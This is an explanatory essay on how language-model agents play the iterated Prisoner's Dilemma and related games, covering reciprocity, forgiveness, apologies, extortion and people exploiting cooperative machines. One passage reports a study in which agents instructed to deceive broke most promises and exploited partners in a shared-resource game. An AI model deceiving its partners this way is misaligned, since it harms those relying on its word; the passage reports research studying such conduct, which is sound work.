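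*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* offers a closer comparison, using human results from 100-round games. The models generally cooperated more than people, especially when the opponent changed from round to round. People cooperated more when the opponent stayed the same, whereas the models as a group cooperated slightly less. People seem to have taken into account that a fixed opponent can return a favour. The evidence is descriptive because the data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical tests the researchers considered.

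### Opponents that react

An agent can recoup the payoff it gives up by cooperating if its opponent reacts to its moves. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models against four opponents whose chance of cooperating depended on both players' previous moves. Two generous opponents opened with cooperation, kept cooperating after mutual cooperation and sometimes cooperated even after being exploited. The other two, which were extortionate, opened with defection, sometimes defected on a cooperating partner and never cooperated after the partner had defected. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each opponent.

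We can use the probabilities that Jung and colleagues list to calculate what two simple agents would earn per round in a long game.

| Opponent | An agent that always cooperates | An agent that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Mild extortion | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Mild generosity | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Strong generosity | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Steady cooperation beats steady defection against all four opponents, but one of the models, Qwen3-8B, reasoned as if its opponent moved at random. In its written reasoning for round 3, it let *p* be the opponent's chance of cooperating, compared 4*p* + 1 with 3*p* and chose to defect. In round 14, it estimated *p* at 0.5 from the record and again compared the payoffs for that round. The arithmetic is right for a random opponent, but here it left out the effect of each defection on what the opponent did next.

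Jung and colleagues measured sensitivity by subtracting a model's cooperation rate with extortionate opponents from its rate with generous ones. The difference was 53 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 33 for a small DeepSeek model. It was only 7 for Gemma 3 and 2 for Olmo 3, and Llama 3.1 cooperated 12 points less with the generous opponents. Llama 3.1 was also 28 points more likely to cooperate after the opponent had exploited it than after mutual cooperation, while Qwen3-8B was 93 points less likely.

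Reminding the models that the best move in one round may not give the best total raised Qwen3-8B's difference from 53 to 80 points, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous opponents. Llama 3.1 hardly changed. Qwen3-8B could evidently respond to a generous opponent but often failed to account for later rounds.

A large difference on this measure does not necessarily mean that a model played well. Models that stopped cooperating with the extortionate opponents ended up near mutual defection, earning about 1 point a round, when steady cooperation would have earned 1.9 or 2.5. But a strong extortioner earns about 3.7 points a round from a partner that always cooperates and only 1 from a partner that always defects. Refusing to be extorted can therefore make sense if the extortioner might change its behaviour, but the opponents in this experiment followed fixed rules.

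### One model against five fixed opponents

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model against both reactive and non-reactive opponents. The model played 50 games against each of five opponents. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but they told the model that each round had a 70 per cent chance of being followed by another. The model saw only the ten most recent rounds and had to infer what kind of opponent it faced.

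At the end of the model's reasoning in each round, Tirapongprasert and colleagues used its next-word probabilities to measure which opponent it assigned the highest probability and how likely it was to choose the best move.

| Opponent | Identified correctly | Probability of the best move |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 96% | 94% |
| Always cooperates | 88% | 83% |
| Random, cooperating half the time | 26% | 87% |
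| Grim trigger | 21% | 88% |
| Tit for tat | 51% | 35% |

The model played well against the random opponent without recognising that it was random. It tended to defect when unsure, which is the right move against a random opponent. An experiment with only random opponents would have made the model look skilled. The same habit worked badly against tit for tat. There, the model would have been more likely to choose the best move (71 per cent) if it had answered before reasoning.

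The 88 per cent against grim trigger is also misleading. Defecting is the best move only after grim trigger has begun to defect, which it does only if the model has defected. The model's average probability of defecting was already 63 per cent in the first ten rounds and rose to 93 per cent in the last ten, so it was mostly choosing the best response to defection that it had provoked.

Against tit for tat, the model's probability of defecting rose from 55 to 73 per cent. When both players keep defecting, tit for tat's record looks the same as that of an opponent that always defects, and the model increasingly mistook one for the other. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where its final answer was wrong, it had considered the right answer earlier in its reasoning and dropped it.

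A player can tell these two opponents apart by cooperating once and seeing how the opponent responds. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, this loses 1 point if the opponent always defects. If the opponent plays tit for tat, returning to cooperation for good earns 7 points on average, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect. The test therefore raises the expected score if the chance of tit for tat is above about 21 per cent. In the last ten rounds, the model's estimate of this chance averaged 43 per cent, but the games were split between those where the estimate was high and those where it was close to zero.

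These results come from one fairly small model, but the comparison between opponents is useful for studying other models too. Affonso, who also tested newer models against fixed strategies, notes that every model then faces the same conditions, so differences in play can't come from how opponents adapt.

### Opponents that change during the game

Changing the opponent's behaviour partway through a game tests whether an agent keeps responding to what its opponent does. An agent could settle on cooperation after ten good rounds and then ignore what follows. Singh and colleagues at Microsoft included such a switch in their experiment with 240 classical strategies. Games lasted either 50 rounds or a random number, with a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. Every pairing played 20 times.

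In the main tournament, the models usually settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative strategies and defected more against those that often defected. Singh and colleagues report that the models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies, partly because they won more games. Counting wins is a weak way to compare the models with tit for tat, which can never outscore its opponent.

When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation fell by about 20 per cent and then slowly recovered. When the opponent began to mix cooperation and defection, the models' cooperation fluctuated by about 5 per cent before settling. Singh and colleagues also recruited ten people, who took 5.4 rounds on average to adapt after a switch, compared with 3.7 for the best model.

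These figures should be treated with caution. The study's introduction reports that the models adapted more slowly than people, which contradicts these results. The text also states that people cooperated more after the switch, although the reported rates are 62.3 per cent for people and 66.8 per cent for the model. The model's reported payoff of 4.01 points a round is also impossible if it is an average over the same rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates in 66.8 per cent of rounds can average at most 3.66 points, even if its opponent always cooperates.

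Adaptation speed is also hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues define it as the number of rounds an agent takes to recover after the switch, but if the new opponent always defects, an agent that returns to its old level of cooperation has failed to adapt. A clearer measure would count the rounds until the agent makes the best reply to the new opponent. For example, if the new opponent always defects, the three-in-ten rule would cooperate for four rounds and then stop.

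### Adapting to partners but not to stakes

An agent may respond to its partners but ignore whether cooperation is worthwhile. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a collective-risk game. Six players begin with 40 units apiece. The game lasts ten rounds, and every round each player pays nothing, 2 units or 4 units into a common pool. The players keep whatever they have left if their payments add up to at least 120 units. Otherwise, they all face the same risk of losing it.

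With an equal split, each player contributes 20 units to reach the target and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units unless the catastrophe happens. A group that wants the highest average payoff should therefore contribute nothing when the risk is below one half and just enough to reach the target when it is above one half.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When each model played with copies of itself, all but Grok contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. Strong risk aversion could explain this, but it can't explain contributions at zero risk, where contributing only loses money. At zero risk, Claude still contributed 20.9 units on average, Gemini 20.0, Qwen 18.0 and Grok 37.4, while GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing.

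Part of the explanation is the standard prompt, which did not specify the player's aim and described the target as one the group "must" reach. Removing such language made little difference. When Huynh and colleagues also stated that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, zero-risk contributions fell to 0.3 units for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen, but stayed at 36.7 for Grok. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at 10 per cent risk (7.7 units) to the equal share at 90 per cent (20.1). When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could usually identify which choice paid better at a given risk, so ignorance of the payoffs does not fully explain the results.

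In another 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners, which always contributed 0, always contributed 2, always contributed 4 or followed the group average. The models played perfectly in only 186 games, in all of which the equal share was the best choice. The next table gives the models' average contribution when their partners always contributed 0 and when they always contributed 4. In both cases, the model's contributions could not affect the outcome, so its best total contribution was zero.

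| Model | Partners always give 0 | Of this, after the outcome was settled | Partners always give 4 | Of this, after the outcome was settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 12.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 32.9 | 16.2 |

The models didn't know that their partners were scripted, so early contributions may have been sensible attempts to build cooperation. Contributions are harder to defend once the pool had either reached 120 or could no longer reach it, because the outcome was then settled. By that point, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna had almost stopped contributing, but Qwen and Grok had not. Some of these late contributions may be due to poor arithmetic, because the prompt did not show the pool's running total.

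Most of the models adapted to their partners, so "without adaptation" is too strong. For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions, while risk explained at most 5 per cent. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a player that always made the best reply. The models also responded to partners in opposite ways. Claude gave about twice as much with generous partners as with partners who gave nothing, which resembles conditional cooperation. GPT-5.6 Luna gave about half as much with generous partners, relying on their contributions instead. Qwen gave the most when its partners gave nothing.

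### Opponents that separate caution from insensitivity

A cautious agent cooperates with partners that have a good record and withdraws from those that don't, while an insensitive agent behaves the same way with every partner. The two can look identical when tested against only one opponent. If Fontana and colleagues had left out the opponent that never defects, Llama 3 would have looked close to an agent that simply prefers to defect.

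The main types of agent can be distinguished by how they play against a few simple opponents. The table shows what each type would do once it has seen enough of the opponent's play, assuming that every agent starts by cooperating except those that always defect.

| Agent | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Against tit for tat | Against a random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious cooperator | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Depends on hostility |
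| Skilled score-maximiser | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Unconditional cooperator | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Constant defector | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |

Playing against an opponent that always defects shows whether an agent cooperates unconditionally. Playing against tit for tat shows whether it always defects, because even a selfish agent gains by cooperating with tit for tat when the game is likely to continue. An opponent that always cooperates distinguishes a cautious agent from a score-maximiser, which exploits it. The model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested correctly identified this opponent and then defected in almost every late round, so it was exploiting the opponent rather than failing to notice how it played.

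Games against these opponents do not show whether a cautious agent understands that its partner is reacting to it or merely counts defections. To find out, researchers could record tit for tat's moves in one game and replay them to the same model in another. The model would face the same defections in the same order, but its own moves would no longer affect them. An agent that only counts defections would cooperate about equally often in both games. An agent that understands that its partner is no longer reacting would try a defection or two, see no retaliation, and then either exploit the recording or cooperate knowing that it is giving up points.

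## Retaliation and forgiveness after a defection

Two probabilities describe most of how an agent responds to its partner. The agent cooperates with probability *p* if its partner cooperated in the previous round, and with probability *q* if its partner defected. It retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, so an agent with *q* = 0.2 defects after four in five of its partner's defections, on average.

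An agent with a high *q* forgives at once. Tit for tat, with *q* = 0, always answers a defection with a defection, but it cooperates again as soon as its partner has, because its *p* stays at 1 regardless of earlier moves.

| Strategy | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 |
| Random, cooperating half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grim trigger, until the other player first defects | 1 | none yet |
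| Grim trigger, from then on | 0 | 0 |

On a chart of *p* against *q*, the first three strategies each occupy a corner. Grim trigger has no fixed place because, after the first defection, it moves to the corner occupied by always defect. This shift affects estimates of *p* and *q* from a record of play. Against the opponent in the first section who played C, D, C, D, C, C, grim trigger cooperates after only one of the three cooperations it can respond to, so its estimated *p* is 0.33. An agent that cooperated at random a third of the time could produce the same figure. Researchers can distinguish the two by estimating *p* separately for the rounds before and after the first defection.

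### One mistake between two reciprocators

Suppose two players use the same strategy, and player A means to cooperate in round 3 but defects by accident.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat, player A | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C |
| Tit for tat, player B | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger, player A | C | C | D | C | D | D | D | D |
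| Grim trigger, player B | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |

The tit for tat players take turns defecting from round 3 on, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The grim trigger players never both cooperate again, and from round 5 each earns 1 point a round.

While the tit for tat players are alternating between cooperation and defection, a second slip is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to start mutual defection. A slip during mutual defection restarts the alternation. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player therefore averages 2.25 points per round, the same as if both chose their moves by flipping coins.

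The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this average is the same for any error rate above zero and below one half, so rarer slips only delay the damage. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average, so a ten-round game usually ends without one. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily low levels of noise sharply reduce tit for tat's performance, and that some unconditional generosity can repair it without inviting exploitation.

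### How much generosity is safe

Generous tit for tat always cooperates after cooperation and sometimes cooperates after defection. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who study how cooperation evolves, made it well known in the early 1990s, using the level of forgiveness that Molander had calculated:

*q* = min { 1 − (T − R) / (R − S), (R − P) / (T − P) }.

Each term is an upper limit on forgiveness, and each blocks a different way of exploiting it.

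The first term covers a player who defects once and then returns to cooperation. The defection gains T − R, or 2 points. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and retaliation lowers the defector's payoff by R − S, or 3 points. The defector gains nothing overall as long as the expected loss, 3(1 − *q*), is at least 2, so *q* can be at most one third.

The second term covers a player who defects in every round. That player earns T whenever the generous player forgives and P otherwise, which averages 1 + 4*q* points per round. This is no more than the 3 points from steady cooperation as long as *q* is at most one half.

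The smaller limit applies, so generous tit for tat forgives one defection in three at these payoffs. If it forgave 40 per cent, a player who defected in every second round would average 3.1 points, more than an honest partner gets. The second limit takes over when mutual defection is nearly as good as mutual cooperation. If P were 2.5 instead of 1, it would fall to one fifth. (The Stanford Encyclopedia gives 25 per cent for the usual payoffs, but the formula it prints yields one third, as do Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*.)

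The formula assumes a very long game. When the game may end before the retaliation, the first limit becomes 1 − (T − R) / (δ(R − S)), where δ is the continuation probability. At δ = 0.9, an agent can safely forgive only about 26 per cent of defections. At δ = 2/3, it can't safely forgive any, because even plain tit for tat barely deters a single defection.

After one slip between two generous players, two retaliations follow on average before cooperation resumes. The next table compares long-run averages per round when both players use the same strategy and each move has a fixed risk of a slip. The last column shows what a constant defector would earn against the strategy in a long game without slips.

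| Strategy | 1% slips | 10% slips | Constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.03 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit for tat | 2.97 | 2.74 | 2.33 |
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 2.89 | 5.00 |

Forgiving one third of defections provides most of the benefit of leniency. Forgiving all of them adds only 0.02 points at the lower error rate and leaves the agent open to unlimited exploitation.

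Tournaments and experiments with people also suggest that generosity helps when there is noise. In one tournament described by the Stanford Encyclopedia, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being altered, and tit for tat came sixth out of 21. It lost to tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and to two versions of DOWNING, a program that had done badly in Axelrod's first tournament because of its pessimistic assumptions. In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) also ran a tournament with noise, in which tit for tat did rather poorly and generous strategies did well. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise reduced people's cooperation when their partner played strict tit for tat, and that a more generous partner helped.

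### Recovering without random forgiveness

Some strategies recover from a slip without relying on random forgiveness. After a slip, two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the next round, receive a low payoff, and so return to cooperation in the round after. The strategy is weak against a constant defector because it cooperates every second round, which gives the defector an average of 3 points per round.

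Contrite tit for tat instead tracks whether each player is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. The strategy retaliates only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. A player who defects by mistake therefore cooperates in the next round and does not answer its partner's single retaliation, so cooperation resumes.

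Contrition works only if both players agree about what happened. Boerlijst and colleagues distinguish errors of action, where a player makes the wrong move, from errors of perception, where it misreads the other's move. If a contrite player wrongly believes that its partner defected, it retaliates, believing this is justified. The partner sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn, and the two then take turns defecting, as two tit for tat players would. Win-stay lose-shift recovers from both kinds of error. For an AI agent, a payment that fails to go through is an error of action, which the agent may be able to detect and make up for. Misreading a delivery record is an error of perception, which gives the agent no reason to think it should make amends.

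### GPT-4 after a single defection

The best-known result on forgiveness in language models is now mainly of historical interest. Akata and colleagues (preprint 2023; *Nature Human Behaviour* 2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models in games with an announced length of ten rounds. A player earned 10 for defecting against a cooperator, 8 for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. One opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

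GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and, after its opponent's single defection, defected in the remaining nine, as grim trigger would. With an opponent that always cooperated, it cooperated throughout, although defecting would have earned more. So it was responding to the defection and had no general habit of exploiting cooperators.

GPT-4 earned 90 points by refusing to forgive, while its opponent earned 10. If GPT-4 had played tit for tat, it would have retaliated once and then cooperated, and both players would have earned 74. The opponent never retaliated, so the experiment could not show how many points refusing to forgive loses against a partner that does.

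The result held in most variations of the prompt. Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, the currency, the cover story and the length of the game. When they varied the names and the currency, both players cooperated in at most 10 per cent of rounds, except in two versions that used coins. They also checked whether GPT-4 had failed to recognise that its opponent would cooperate again. When told in advance that the opponent would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which was the highest-scoring response.

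In the preprint, GPT-4 did forgive when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. It began cooperating again in round 3, when tit for tat would have. The payoffs and the opponent's moves were unchanged, and the prompt only added an innocent explanation for the defection. People also forgive more readily when they know that the other player can make mistakes.

GPT-4's strictness does not seem to have been calculated deterrence. Retaliation meant to protect future cooperation should depend on whether more rounds are likely, but in further tests GPT-4 played the same way in the last round as before and did not respond to changes in the probability that the game would continue.

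Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4. The players did not know whether their partner was human. Some faced the standard version, and others faced a version that predicted the person's next move before choosing its own. Mutual cooperation was slightly more common with the second version, but the players' scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not measurably improve. The team did not use the prompt about mistakes in this experiment, so it is unclear whether a more forgiving GPT-4 would have been a better partner for people.

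Current models differ greatly in how they treat a partner that has just exploited them. In the preprint, the models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of one), without reasoning first.

### Apologies and the moves that follow

A player who defected by mistake, or who regrets defecting, can also say so. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied whether cooperation follows when language models apologise. They told two copies of a model the outcome of a previous round that had never been played. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and gave a reason. After seeing each other's messages, both chose their next move.

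In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also offer compensation by taking over some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers cases where one agent exploited the other and then apologised. The middle columns come from the experiment without compensation and the last two from the experiment with it.

| Model | Apologiser then cooperated | Exploited partner then cooperated | Offered compensation | Mutual cooperation after compensation |
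|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

When GPT-5.5 or Gemini apologised, it reliably cooperated next, but the copy it had exploited often defected anyway. Claude did not always apologise, which made its apologies informative. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated 73 per cent of the time if it had apologised and 41 per cent if it had not. Mistral's apologies did not reliably predict cooperation. After mutual defection, it cooperated about half the time if it had apologised and 94 per cent of the time if it had not.

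Gemini's results fit the idea that compensation should make an apology more convincing because it costs something, but Claude's go the other way. When Gemini apologised without paying, it always cooperated next, but its partner defected in 18 of 22 cases. When it also paid, its partner always cooperated. Claude's apologies were followed by mutual cooperation in 9 of 16 cases without payment and only 3 of 14 with it. The models chose when to apologise and pay, so none of these comparisons shows that the apology or the payment caused what followed.

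Some of the mismatch between the agents' messages and their moves looks like confusion about the rules. Option A was defection, but Claude sometimes proposed that both players choose it as a way to cooperate. Mistral did something similar in all 30 cases in the second experiment where it had been exploited. It apologised, spoke of rebuilding trust, encouraged both players to choose Option A and then chose it. Its partner cooperated in 21 of these cases. Anyone who knew that Option A meant defection could have predicted Mistral's move from its message, despite the apology.

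The second experiment roughly indicates how forgiving these models are. After being exploited, GPT-5.5 defected in the next round in 2 of 60 cases, Claude in 28, Gemini in 39 and Mistral in 59. The agents had exchanged messages first, always with a copy of themselves, so these figures are not pure estimates of 1 − *q*. Ufeoshi and colleagues recorded only one move after each apology, so they could not see whether restored cooperation lasted.

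### Messages in games with unintended moves

Exchanging messages can end mutual retaliation in longer games. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, copies of a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, played 30 rounds in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped. Only some pairs could send a one-sentence message each round.

In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. Each agent then responded to the other's latest move, so one began cooperating again just as the other retaliated. By round 20, both had concluded that the other would not cooperate again, and they defected until the end. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated again in round 18.

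Across the games, messages raised from 9 to 22 per cent the chance that an agent with neutral instructions returned to cooperation after mutual defection, which is still a modest level of forgiveness. With messages, two neutral agents averaged 2.33 points a round. Over 30 rounds with the same error rate, two silent tit for tat players would average about 2.37, and two silent generous tit for tat players about 2.75.

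*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* also tested agents instructed to deceive. They broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, compared with about 1 per cent for neutral agents. In the two-player game, deceptive agents averaged 1.69 points a round against neutral agents, less than neutral agents scored with each other, because a partner could stop cooperating with the liar.

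Defection was profitable in a game where four agents shared a resource. Each could harvest it or do the cleaning that kept it productive, which earned no points. Without messages, a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points a round, while the others earned 2.14 each. With messages, the deceptive agent earned 7.13 and the others 1.38 each, as it often promised to clean and then harvested instead. The others could not punish it without also hurting each other, because anyone who stopped cleaning reduced the harvest for the whole group.

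### What decides between strictness and leniency

Strict retaliation can deter defection because a partner that expects it has less to gain from defecting. Grim trigger's punishment is harsher than tit for tat's, so it can deter defection in games too short for tit for tat to do so. The argument for leniency is that some defections are accidents, and punishing an accident can destroy a partnership that both sides wanted to keep.

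The rate of accidental defections matters mainly in relation to the length of the game. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of being a slip, two grim trigger players have an 82 per cent chance of finishing ten rounds without one, so their strictness usually does no harm. Over several hundred rounds, a slip is almost certain, and it ends their cooperation. But more noise does not always call for more forgiveness. As the chance of a slip approaches one half, moves stop carrying information about intentions, retaliation no longer teaches the other player anything, and constant defection becomes the best reply.

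How well forgiveness works also depends on the mix of partners. Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which strategies that scored well became more common. Most runs that began with a varied sample ended in constant defection. When the sample included a strategy very close to tit for tat, that strategy survived in small numbers until the defectors had no one left to exploit, and then displaced them. Generous tit for tat later replaced it. A strict strategy was needed to remove the defectors, but a more forgiving one did better once they were gone.

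An agent that remembers more than one round can also judge each defection by the partner's record. Suppose 90 per cent of partners mean to cooperate but defect by mistake 1 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent defect at random in half of all rounds. If a partner defects in round 1, the chance that it was a mistake is about 15 per cent. If it defects for the first time in round 11, the chance is over 99 per cent. Retaliation makes sense in the first case and forgiveness in the second, but an agent with a fixed *q* responds to both the same way.

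## Conservative and unconditional cooperation

Cooperative agents differ in how much defection they tolerate. A conservative cooperator keeps cooperating only with a partner that rarely defects, while an unconditional cooperator cooperates no matter what its partner does. Ordinary conditional cooperation lies between the two. Tit for tat, for example, answers each defection with just one of its own.

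To make the difference exact, suppose an agent cooperates as long as its partner has defected at most *k* times in the last ten rounds. The middle columns of the table show how often this agent cooperates, after the first ten rounds, with a partner that defects at random in 5 or 30 per cent of rounds. The last two columns show the points over 100 rounds if the partner knows the rule and spaces out its defections to defect as often as the rule allows.

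| Defections tolerated (*k*) | Cooperates with a 5% defector | Cooperates with a 30% defector | Points for a partner that uses the allowance | Points for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 3% | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 91% | 15% | 320 | 270 |
| 3 | Over 99% | 65% | 360 | 210 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 500 | 0 |

An agent with *k* = 0 is conservative, and one with *k* = 10 is unconditional. No sharp line separates conservative from ordinary conditional cooperation, but grim trigger is clearly conservative, and so was Llama 3 in 2024, which cooperated at a high rate only with an opponent that never defected.

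The last two columns measure exploitability, which is how much an opponent can gain at the agent's expense by defecting. Steady cooperation earns each player 300 points. If the agent tolerates three defections in every ten rounds and its partner uses all three, the partner earns 60 points more than this and the agent earns 90 fewer. But an agent that tolerates no defections withholds cooperation in 40 per cent of rounds even when its partner defects by mistake in only one round in twenty.

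### Caution about starting and about continuing

An agent's opening move is weak evidence of how conservative it is, because an agent can be quick to start cooperating and also quick to stop. Grim trigger, for example, starts by cooperating but defects forever once its partner defects. Suspicious tit for tat starts by defecting, but after that it cooperates whenever its partner cooperated in the previous round, just as tit for tat does.

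Four pairings over 100 rounds show what each kind of caution is worth.

| Player A | Player B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 0 | 500 |
| Tit for tat | Always defect | 99 | 104 |
| Tit for tat | Tit for tat | 300 | 300 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | Suspicious tit for tat | 100 | 100 |

Against a constant defector, an agent that always cooperates earns nothing over 100 rounds. Tit for tat earns nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 99, which is one point less than an agent that defects from the start.

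Two suspicious players never cooperate, although each would return cooperation if the other began. Either could end the deadlock by cooperating in rounds 1 and 2 and copying its partner after that. This would raise its score from 100 to 297 points with another suspicious player, and lower it from 100 to 98 with a constant defector. The attempt therefore raises the expected score if the chance that the partner is suspicious, rather than a constant defector, is above about 1 per cent. Unconditional cooperation invites exploitation, but too much caution about starting can prevent cooperation between agents that both want it.

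### How unconditional cooperators shelter defectors

An agent that never retaliates also affects players it never meets, because it helps defection persist. In a hypothetical population, 40 per cent of players always cooperate, 40 per cent play tit for tat and 20 per cent always defect. Each player meets the others in proportion to their numbers, for 100 rounds at a time. Constant defectors score highest, averaging 262 points a game, compared with 260 for tit for tat players and 240 for unconditional cooperators.

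If all the unconditional cooperators switched to tit for tat, tit for tat's average score would stay at 260, while the defectors' average would fall to 103. If players tend to copy whichever strategy scores best, defection would spread in the original population and die out in the new one.

A population of tit for tat players can become vulnerable to defectors by drifting toward unconditional cooperation. While there are no defectors, tit for tat and always cooperate both earn 300 points, so nothing stops the share of unconditional cooperators from growing. Once that share passes about half, a new defector outscores everyone. Accidental moves speed up the drift. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, an unconditional cooperator averages 2.96 points a round among tit for tat players, who average 2.25 with each other.

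### Extortion

An extortioner earns more than a constant defector from a partner that adapts, because it rewards cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile, while a constant defector gives its partner no reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can enforce an unequal division of the gains by itself, using only the previous round's moves.

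Take an extortioner that demands three times its partner's gain, where a gain is whatever a player earns above the 1 point a round from mutual defection. It chooses its next move as follows:

- After mutual cooperation, it cooperates with probability 11/13.
- After cooperating with a defector, it cooperates with probability 1/2.
- After defecting on a cooperator, it cooperates with probability 7/26.
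- After mutual defection, it always defects.

The table shows the average points per round in a long game.

| How often the partner cooperates | Partner | Extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| At random, half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

In every row, the extortioner gains three times as much as its partner. A partner that learns by trial and error and cares only about its own score will therefore move towards full cooperation, raising the extortioner's score with every step.

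Tit for tat does not give in to extortion. In a long game it scores the same as its opponent, and the extortioner's rule allows equal scores only when both players get 1 point a round. Compared with giving in, tit for tat loses 0.91 points a round and denies the extortioner 2.73. This loss benefits tit for tat only if the extortioner can change. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

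*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) explains that extortioners do worse as they spread, because they meet each other more often and two extortioners hold each other to a gain of zero. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones unless they can recognise each other. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), strategies that forgive defectors dominate in all but the smallest populations.

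These results are less reassuring when extortioners rarely meet each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* also finds that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. AI agents dealing with people could be another such case. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long and people knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs outscored generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs had a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

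### How people treat cooperative machines

People may also exploit machines that cooperate. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people in the United States treated human and AI partners in one-shot games. It tested whether people cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish or because they are more willing to exploit them.

The clearest evidence comes from a trust game with 403 participants. The first player could end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who could either choose 70 points each or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. When the first player was human, 75 per cent of second players chose the equal split, compared with only 34 per cent when it was an AI agent. Low expectations can't explain the gap, because the second players knew that their partner had already cooperated.

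The gap was smaller in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where 49 per cent cooperated with a human and 36 per cent with an AI agent. The Stag Hunt tested whether people simply wanted to beat the machine, because defecting on a cooperator in that game puts a player ahead of the partner but earns less than cooperating. Cooperation with AI agents was 80 per cent, not significantly below the 86 per cent with humans, so most people who exploited the machines in the other games seem to have done so for the money. People also reported feeling guilty about exploiting other people but not about exploiting machines.

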